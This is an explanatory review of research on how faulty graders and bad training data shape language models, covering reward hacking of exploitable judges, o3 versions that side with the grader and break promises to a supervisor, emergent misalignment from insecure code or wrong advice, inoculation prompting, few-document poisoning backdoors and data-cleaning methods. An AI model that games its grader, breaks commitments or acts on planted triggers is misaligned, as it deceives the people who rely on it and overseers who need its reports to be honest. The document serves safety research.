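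Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of answer each word tended to appear in. Answers with "Certainly" usually contained sound reasoning, so rewarding the word did not discourage correct arithmetic. Rewarding "python" reinforced a way of answering that rarely gave the right result. The effect also depended on how common a phrase was at the start, since rare phrases that went with wrong answers usually disappeared during training and did no harm.

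The initial error rate was therefore a poor guide to the outcome. One checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value, and learning stalled. Another accepted close answers on only one side and made fewer mistakes at first, but the result was worse, probably because it steadily pushed the model toward answers that were too high or too low. Using an accurate checker at every tenth training step largely repaired the stalled cases. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step.

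The same thing happens with real checkers. In a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge was a language model that could be fooled by the opening words of an answer. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Greater capability doesn't necessarily protect a model from this, since, as Gupta and Joshi point out, a model too weak to produce the text that fools a judge can't exploit it.

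### Following the grader instead of the user

Egashira and colleagues' models each learned one trick for passing one checker. A more capable model might learn a broader strategy of working out what the *grader*, the program that scores it, rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the user, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

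Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated siding with the grader from siding with users. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, the method Slocum and colleagues used to implant false claims. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Neither style was better, so if the model's code moved toward whichever style it believed the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader.

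Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between users and the leadership, the result changed much less between versions. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general. However, of the four tests they examined most closely, two showed a clear rise and two gave mixed results.

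In a further test, with more at stake than coding style, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
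|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that honesty would score well, so it was not simply less honest. A second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify a report, showed a similar widening.

Later versions might instead be better at absorbing the documents, or might reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them. Højmark and colleagues checked these explanations and several others and found that none adequately explained the results, but they could not rule out that something in the documents favored the grader.

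If they are right, a grader's systematic mistakes could do more damage late in training than early, because the model has become better at working out what the grader rewards and more likely to provide it. Exploiting a faulty grader also seems to strengthen the habit. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tests. In one comparison of coding styles, it shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 for the original model. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the same comparison gave 15 points, up from 2.

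## When wrong examples change behaviour beyond the task

Wrong examples can also change a model's behavior on subjects that the examples never mention. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The users in these examples hadn't asked for unsafe code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, because a model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users want.

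Most of the evidence suggests that wrong examples change behaviour beyond the task most strongly when a model trains on many bad answers as its own replies, and when those answers look harmful or implausible given what it has already learned. Honest mistakes that sound right seem much less likely to have this effect. If they did, careless labels could do much more damage than a drop in accuracy suggests. Nobody appears to have tested sarcastic replies written by people.

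### The original experiment

In the best-known result, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that this figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model.

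Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One had secure code in reply to the same requests. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. The second is more informative because the model still learned to write exactly the same faulty code, and only the reason for writing it had changed.

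*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) then showed that code was not essential. The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, which they defined as intent to harm or control people, or encouraging illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

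The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when Wang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A grader's score carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that the training drew on something the model had already learned.

### What kind of speaker gives such answers

Their explanation is that a pretrained model has learned to represent many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model more likely to imitate a malicious speaker, because this reduces the loss on the training examples. The model then produces not only bad advice but also the opinions such a speaker would have about women, money and world domination.

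Bayes' rule gives a simplified version of the argument, which extends the mixture account of forum posts to the model's own replies:

odds of a malicious speaker after the examples = odds before × [p(examples, if malicious) ÷ p(examples, if helpful)]

Suppose the odds that a speaker is malicious start at 1 to 10,000, and a malicious speaker gives dangerous advice 90% of the time while a helpful one gives it 10% of the time. Each dangerous answer then multiplies the odds by nine, and after five of them the odds are about 6 to 1 in favor of malice. If the user has asked for insecure code to teach a class, a helpful speaker would supply it too, so each answer multiplies the odds by only about one. This would explain the second control. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow this calculation and needs many more examples, but the examples may push the model in the same direction.

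Wang and colleagues looked for such speakers inside GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns called *features*. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models, and then the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. A "bad boy persona" sometimes came up in the o3-mini models' written reasoning.

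Other groups have found much the same in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Amplifying a single feature in one of them produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning on bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the persona before any harmful fine-tuning, which is better evidence that the persona already existed in the model.

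This still doesn't explain why the behaviour spreads, since a model could reduce its loss just as well by learning to give bad advice only about cars. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn such a narrow rule, but that the general rule is more stable and efficient. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict the broad effect.

### How many bad examples it takes

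Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of wrong ones. With insecure code, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the examples were bad. With subtly wrong health advice, 25% was enough. Both are high error rates for a fine-tuning set that has had any checking. However, the toxic persona feature had already risen noticeably with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

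The effect was also easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. When they instead used 120 good health answers, the score fell to 0.5%, even though those answers had nothing to do with programming.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a model with a low misalignment score can still be substantially misaligned. They mixed insecure code with helpful chat replies in the training data, then asked the usual questions once plainly and once with an instruction to answer in a template that looked like Python code.

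| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, template | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment appeared with the template even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mix, so a developer who asked only questions without the template would have wrongly concluded that a little good data had solved the problem. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

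The speaker account is consistent with this. A training set of good chat and bad code best fits someone who is helpful in conversation and malicious when writing code, and the models learned to behave roughly that way. Adding the good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After training on 10,000 helpful replies, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the template, still about ten times the rate without it.

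### Jokes and honest mistakes

If models learn to imitate the kind of person who would give an answer, then jokes and mistakes should have different effects. Someone who sincerely believes that the bridge opened in 1923 is misinformed but not hostile, so training on that answer should make a model less accurate but not malicious. Someone who recommends glue for pizza is joking, so training on many such replies should produce a model that jokes when it ought to help. Some of those jokes will be harmful if a user takes them literally.

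The part about jokes has indirect support. Of the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues linked six to sarcasm, three directly and three more loosely. One of the six is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Training on obviously wrong answers made some of the sarcasm features more active than training on subtly wrong ones did, and the resulting models gave more satirical or absurd replies. Vetter and colleagues also found that sarcasm features became more active in all four of their models. In both studies, though, the bad advice was written by a language model and was not meant as humor. A direct test would fine-tune one model on real sarcastic replies to real questions and another on the same replies marked as jokes.

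Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues ran the closest test of honest mistakes in *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while an extreme one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four subjects, misalignment increased with how strongly the original model had disbelieved the answers.

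After training, the models wrote the wrong answers but still gave the right ones more probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this conflict causes the misalignment. A model that asserts what it represents as false is doing something like lying, and consistent with this, the features for dishonesty and overconfidence became more active.

Wilder answers differ from milder ones in more than believability, so the researchers also varied how deeply the trained model believed a claim while keeping the claim the same. They took 12 recent news events and invented a false outcome for each. They generated one set of training answers by telling a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. They generated the other by describing a world in which the outcome was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. The second set made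 the trained model believe the false outcome more deeply, and produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. The two sets also differed in wording, so belief may not fully explain the difference in misalignment.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. But subtly wrong medical advice can still be dangerous, and the model may well detect the danger. Their grader also counted satirical and absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, which would lower the misalignment scores of models trained on obviously wrong answers.

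The findings on belief suggest that a model will probably learn a popular misconception in human text as fact, because it is easy to believe, and otherwise behave as before. An absurd joke is much harder to implant as a belief, as Slocum and colleagues found with false laws of physics, but if a model has to repeat the joke as a sincere answer, its character may change more. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used answers from models told to be wrong, though, and people's mistakes could differ from those.

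There is also some doubt about whether human writing causes emergent misalignment at all. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found villains, domination and cynical opinion pieces. They turned a thousand of these pages into replies, keeping the human wording apart from some tidying, and fine-tuned three models on them. In the run with the most misalignment, 4.6% of answers were misaligned and 32% were incoherent. When models were instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same pages, the misalignment rate reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent.

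Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the question-and-answer format or the machine-written wording. Wang and colleagues likewise saw broad misalignment from human-written data only in models that were slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Xing and colleagues reported higher scores for traits such as narcissism after training on viral posts, but that is a much milder change than praising Nazis.

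### Asking for the bad behavior

If training on insecure code doesn't harm a model's character when the code was requested, a developer could add such requests deliberately. In this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, the developer puts an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior before each training example, then leaves it out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the method on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on math questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered without them, but often still in Spanish.

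They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code, but were far less misaligned on other tasks. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the misalignment rate in GPT-4.1 mini fell from about 20% to about 3%. The instruction has to describe the behavior, since a similar one that said only that the model writes code for users did not help.

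Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. For example, if the instruction raises the probability of each token in a bad answer from 10% to 80%, the upward push on each token's score falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

One of the three datasets is hard to reconcile with the idea that models infer malice. It consisted of unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it still caused misalignment, which the "evil" instruction reduced. Tan and colleagues think the model perceives ill intent even here. Training on any sufficiently odd answers may also make the model less likely to speak as its usual helpful assistant, which would be worrying for anyone who fine-tunes on eccentric forum posts.

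The protection often fails when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found that "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could do the same. They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against a dataset that leads it to identify as Hitler when questions have a particular format. Without inoculation, the model did so in 31% of answers. Nine of ten inoculated models almost never did, but restoring the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

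Recent work suggests that whether a prompt brings back the trained behaviour depends more on the model's internal state than on the prompt's meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour the closer the model's internal state is to its state under the training instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar weakness when training used an invented marker word, and negating the instruction often failed to stop the behaviour.

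The control with educational requests had the same flaw. When Dubiński and colleagues presented the usual questions as preparation for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on that control gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. Misalignment was lower when the model being trained had written the bad answers itself. For a set of deliberately wrong trivia answers, it was 11.6% under the original instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them.

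A developer could similarly add "Reply with a joke" before each sarcastic post. This would teach the model when to joke, but even if the developer could find every sarcastic post, an ordinary request for something funny might later trigger other behaviour the model learned from those posts, as well as jokes.

### Toxic text in pretraining

All of this concerns fine-tuning, where the bad text appears as the model's own reply. In pretraining, it appears as something that people write and can be useful. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that filtering toxic text out of pretraining made models less likely to write it but also worse at recognizing it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when a developer adds toxic text and then tries to suppress the toxicity.

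They trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same amount of clean web text from C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total text. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. *Steering* shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text while it writes. *DPO* fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

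The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% toxic text. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100, and the loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
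| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model, as expected, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Strong steering reduced its toxicity to 2.6 but also damaged its general ability to predict text, so that figure is not the fairest comparison. Medium steering of this model raised loss about as much as strong steering of the clean model, and toxicity was 8.2 for this model and 19.8 for the clean one. With steering, the benefit of adding toxic text was greatest at around 10% and shrank beyond that. The added posts helped very little with ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, where toxicity was 37.6 with them and 39.3 without.

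Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples has no separate direction for toxicity, so steering away from it disturbs other concepts as well, and that more examples make the direction more distinct. In line with this, simple classifiers identified toxic text better from the internal state of a model trained with 4chan data than from one trained without it, by about one percentage point on average.

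Sarcasm might work the same way, since a model trained without any can hardly learn to avoid it. It is less clear that falsehood would, because a wrong date looks like a right one, while abuse has its own vocabulary. The models were also very small, and those trained with toxic text were trained on more text in total, which may account for some of the difference.

### When a few documents are enough

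Most of the experiments above involve large amounts of bad text, but models can learn one kind of pattern from very little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, which teach a model to produce nonsense whenever a rare phrase appears. The same number of planted documents, a few hundred, worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Further training on clean text weakened a similar planted pattern only slowly.

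So the share of bad text is sometimes the wrong thing to measure. Forty correct pages about a bridge outweigh a few wrong ones because they answer the same question, but if a phrase appears only in the bad examples, no amount of ordinary text contradicts the response a model learns to it. "Vegetative electron microscopy" may have survived for a similar reason, since hardly anyone writes about what the phrase doesn't mean. The result doesn't apply directly to ordinary mistakes and jokes, because they usually concern things that other people also discuss.

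### Whether capability helps

Size made no difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but there is evidence that larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. Only two became consistently misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. It was 0.90 when they trained on medical advice.

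Small models can also become misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers over 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Vetter and colleagues' models, which had at most 27 billion parameters, reached rates of 17% to 35%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that such rates depend on the grader, the scoring threshold and the training setup, and that a model can look misaligned when it has only become less capable.

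The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein adjusted their models' parameters 43 times, while Vetter and colleagues did so about 340 times with the same number of examples. Misalignment appeared late in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, after models had learned 93% of the task on average. In five of seven cases, a developer could have stopped training before misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

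Larger models may also be more susceptible because they know more. A model that can't spot a security hole can't tell the insecure code from normal code, and a model that has never learned where the Eiffel Tower is can't recognize Madrid as a wrong answer. If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are right that disbelief drives the effect, a more capable model will disbelieve more of the wrong answers in its training data and so be affected by more of them. The difference would be greatest for subtle errors, because even small models can recognize blatant ones. The largest models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and the explanation is untested. One could test it by measuring how many of the security holes each model can find before fine-tuning.

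## Using a capable model to clean its own training data

A model can learn an error that it can recognize, but a developer can use that ability to clean the data before training. A model reads the candidate text and flags whatever looks wrong or worthless. The developer then removes the flagged text, labels it, gives it less weight, or has the model rewrite it. A more capable model can produce better data, so capability can partly make up for poor source text.

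Cleaning training data with a capable model works well on junk and scattered errors. It works much less well on misconceptions that the cleaning model has also learned, and many of the methods in use don't check whether a text is true.

Usually a finished model cleans the training data for a new one, and in many experiments the finished model is much larger. In those experiments, some of the gain comes from passing on the larger model's abilities, which developers of frontier models can't count on.

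### Scoring documents and claims

Sachdeva and colleagues asked a language model whether each document contained an "informative signal" for pretraining. They told the model that an informative text is well formatted, contains some usable knowledge of the world and has no harmful content. A document's score is the probability that the model answers "yes", and the developer keeps the highest-scoring documents.

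Gemma 7B, used as the judge, selected about 18 billion of the 184 billion tokens in C4. A model with 800 million parameters trained on those tokens did as well as would be expected of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on all of C4. A model of the same size performed like one with 797 million parameters when trained on a tenth chosen by a conventional quality classifier, and like one with 713 million when trained on a random tenth. Larger judges helped more when the trained model was larger, and they rejected advertising copy that small judges let through. Google used a variant of the method to give low-quality text less weight when training its Gemma 3 models.

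The prompt does not tell the model to check whether the document is true, and "usable knowledge" can be wrong. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* describes a method that aims to remove false claims, and in this one a model does clean its own data. The model writes several biographies of each person, and another model splits them into single claims. A simple classifier then uses the first model's internal state on each claim to predict whether the claim is true. The developer drops the claims the classifier rejects, combines the rest and fine-tunes the first model on the result.

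The table shows the share of correct claims when Mistral 7B wrote biographies of new people.

| Fine-tuning text | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% |
| Its own text, claims dropped at random | 53.4% |
| Its own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% |
| Its own text, checked by its internal state | 76.6% |

Wikipedia is more accurate than the model's own writing, but training on it gave worse results than training on that writing after either kind of check. Earlier studies suggest this is because fine-tuning on true but unfamiliar facts can lead a model to state things it doesn't know. Part of the gain over the original model came from writing less. The average biography shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and the model declined to write one 29% of the time. The classifier also depended partly on outside sources, because it was trained on claims about 250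 other people that a program had checked against Wikipedia.

### Filtering tokens and masking the loss

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard an entire thread, even if it contains nine sensible answers and one joke about glue. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. A small classifier marks the unwanted tokens, which the developer can handle in two ways. *Loss masking* leaves the marked tokens in the model's input but excludes the model's predictions of them from the loss. *Removal* also excludes those predictions, and it replaces each marked token in the input with a placeholder.

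If a page states that the capital of France is Berlin, training normally pushes the model strongly toward predicting "Berlin", and masking that word removes the push. The model still trains on the rest of the page. That could help if the next user corrects the mistake, since the model can learn what a correction looks like. But the model could still learn the error from an unmasked sentence, such as one about visiting the Eiffel Tower while in Berlin.

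Rathi and Radford tested both versions on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After removal, a 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. After document filtering, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. They also tested how easily someone could restore the model's medical ability through fine-tuning. This took about twice as much text after masking as after document filtering, and more than four times as much after removal as after masking.

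These results show how precisely a developer can remove text that a classifier can find. Medical text is easier to find than a false date, because medicine has its own vocabulary and a false date looks just like a true one. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in errors made the filter much less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by marking far more text for filtering and training a larger model, which could learn the wanted material from what was left.

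*PretrainRL* (2026) describes a method that goes a step beyond masking. It searches for falsehoods to which the model already assigns high probability, then uses reinforcement learning to make them less likely so that less probable truths can become more likely. *PretrainRL* reports fewer false answers on three public tests. The method is well suited to popular misconceptions, but the developer needs a reliable source for the right answers.

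### Rewriting web text

A developer can have a model rewrite a poor web page instead of throwing it away. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes ReWire, a method in which Llama 3.3 70B identifies the page's purpose, reasons about how to achieve it and writes an improved version. A quality classifier then picks the best results.

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) used much smaller rewriters, with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and trained them by reinforcement learning to raise a quality score while keeping the original's meaning, structure and approximate length. They then trained new models either on filtered web text alone or on an equal mix of that text and rewritten pages. The table gives average scores on 22 tests, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

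| Size of new model | Web text only | With Wikipedia-style rewrites (7B rewriter) | With ReWire (70B) | With RePro (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 19.0 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 21.7 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.6 | 28.3 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 35.4 | 34.0 | 35.6 | 36.7 |

A rewriter with 1 billion parameters did better than one 70 times its size, so careful training can matter more for rewriting than raw capability. It also improved the data for a model larger than itself. The relative gain shrank from 14.5% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest, though the largest had twice as much web text. Rewriting did more than add variety, since the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored only 27.1 when Yu and Xiong loosened the filter to get the same amount of extra text from the original pages.

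Rewriting can also add errors. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), 57% of an untrained generator's answers were unfaithful to the source document. After training with a reward for faithfulness, 96.1% of its answers were faithful, compared with 55% when the reward covered only quality. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports factual errors in 1.8% of real documents, 15.1% of documents a model generated from a smaller collection, and 8.7% of those generated from a larger one. That method writes new documents instead of rewriting old ones, so the model has more opportunity to make things up.

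*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) audited 501 rewritten texts from a medical collection. When the source was thin or garbled, the model that rewrote it sometimes made up a fluent clinical story. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and in one case reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline.

Even a faithful rewriter keeps factual errors. If a page wrongly says that a bridge opened in 1923, the rewritten version will too, but in encyclopedic prose and without the spelling mistakes that might have helped a model recognize the writer as unreliable. Irony is at greater risk, because a rewriter that takes "Wonderful bridge, only forty minutes to get across this morning" literally may turn the complaint into a false statement that commuters like the bridge.

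*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model to keep the beginning of each document and rewrite the next 128 tokens. The stronger model then compares the original, the rewrite and the trained model's own attempts, and training favors the best. Further training a 1.4-billion-parameter model with this method improved its factuality by 36.2% relative to ordinary pretraining on the same kind of text. But the prompt for judging factuality told the judge to assume that the human-written continuation was accurate, so a model that gave the right date where the human had given a wrong one would be scored lower. The method can reduce how much a model invents, but with this judge it would not correct errors in the human text.

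### Labeling the source

A developer can also keep all the text and tell the model where each page came from, usually by putting the page's web address before its text during training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes a version that leaves the addresses out for the last 10% of training, so the finished model can work without them.

Detailed labels speed up learning. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that models trained on 60 billion tokens with these labels matched the test results of ordinary training on 100 billion. Coarse labels in the same position made no noticeable difference, and combining web addresses with detailed quality scores worked no better than using only one of them.

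When a document's web address is missing, a capable model can supply a label instead. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to describe each document in two or three words, such as "gaming forum", and these descriptions worked about as well as web addresses. The paper suggests that the model may learn which sources are useful and prioritize them, or that shared labels may just help it organize what it learns from related documents. Only the first would lead it to discount claims from a joke forum, and the result with topic labels suggests that the second plays a part. Labels are therefore an easy way to separate kinds of text, but there is little evidence yet that they protect a model from false claims in ordinary web pages.

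### Errors that the cleaner shares

A model that has learned a misconception will not filter out text that repeats it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 forum answers, 200 of them wrong. Of the wrong answers, 40 repeat one misconception in reply to the same question, which also has 20 right answers. The other 160 are unrelated slips spread over many questions. The developer could use either of two filters, neither of which removes right answers. The first misses 20% of all errors at random. The second catches every slip but misses every instance of the misconception.

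| | No filter | Random misses | Misses the misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers left | 1,000 | 840 | 840 |
| Wrong answers left | 200 (20%) | 40 (4.8%) | 40 (4.8%) |
| Wrong answers that repeat the misconception | 40 of 200 | 8 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Right answers to that question | 20 of 60 (33%) | 20 of 28 (71%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Right answers to other questions | 780 of 940 (83%) | 780 of 812 (96%) | 780 of 780 (100%) |

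A developer who sampled the remaining data would find the same error rate with either filter. But a model that gives the most common answer would be right about the misconception only after the first filter. The second leaves errors that are consistent with each other, and in Krestnikov's experiments errors of that kind usually eliminated the correct answer's advantage.

Filtering again helps only if the second round makes different mistakes. Another filter with independent random misses would cut the 40 remaining errors to 8, while rerunning the filter that accepts the misconception would leave all 40.

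Many pipelines pass such biases on, because a large model labels a sample of pages and a small classifier learns to copy its labels. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), students rated the educational value of 100 web pages from 0 to 5, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The researchers had chosen pages whose classifier scores changed a lot with style, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

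One option is to use several models as judges. Sachdeva and colleagues found that different language models ranked documents quite differently, so one may catch what another misses. But models trained on the same web text may well share its popular misconceptions, even when they disagree about quality. Checking against a trusted source or a calculation is better where possible. Greater capability also helps with errors that a model could work out from other things it knows, though Rathi and Radford point out that their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained. As models improve, it becomes harder to find a much more capable model to clean their training data.

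### What a quality score measures

Quality classifiers have a different weakness, because their scores don't depend on truth. A developer trains one to tell a small reference set, such as good answers to questions, from ordinary web text. If the classifier learns this perfectly, and the two sets are equally large in its training, a document's score is:

score = p(document in reference set) ÷ [p(document in reference set) + p(document in web text)]

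In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of filtering does not select pages that resemble the reference set, as many researchers had assumed it did. They trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections of web text. Scores on a set of school science questions generally rose, but for most reference sets the loss on the reference set eventually rose too, in some cases above its level with no filter.

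The formula explains this. Suppose one kind of document makes up 10% of both the reference set and the web, and another makes up 2% of the reference set but only 0.1% of the web. The first scores 0.5 and the second 0.95, although the first is five times as common in the reference set. The classifier favors documents that are unlike most of the web, and Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that it helps mainly by removing bad text. In one test, they used the best-scoring fifth of a web collection as the reference set for a second round of filtering. A model trained directly on that fifth answered 50.1% of the science questions correctly, while one trained on the top 1% from the second round answered 53.8% correctly.

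The concern that classifiers don't select for truth therefore remains, although resemblance to a reference set doesn't fully explain their scores. Nait Saada and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect style and subject. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model restyle 100,000 web pages as Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages moved from rejected to accepted. The restyling may have made some of these pages clearer, but the instructions didn't allow it to make them more accurate.

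### Losing sarcasm and losing text

A model trained without any sarcasm may fail to understand sarcastic users. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from toxic text, which models recognize less well after filters remove it from pretraining data. However, Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data filtered to remove medical text could still tell medical tokens from others nearly as well as unfiltered models could, perhaps because the medical words were unfamiliar. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Sarcasm is more like toxicity than medicine in this respect, because it uses ordinary words that also appear in the sincere text a model is trained on.

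Removing the posts that a sarcasm detector flags is also wasteful, because in ordinary text it flags many sincere posts for each sarcastic one. Masking and labeling avoid most of the damage because the model still reads the posts. Tan and colleagues similarly argue for leaving bad openings in place, because a model that never sees poor text in training can't learn to respond well to it.

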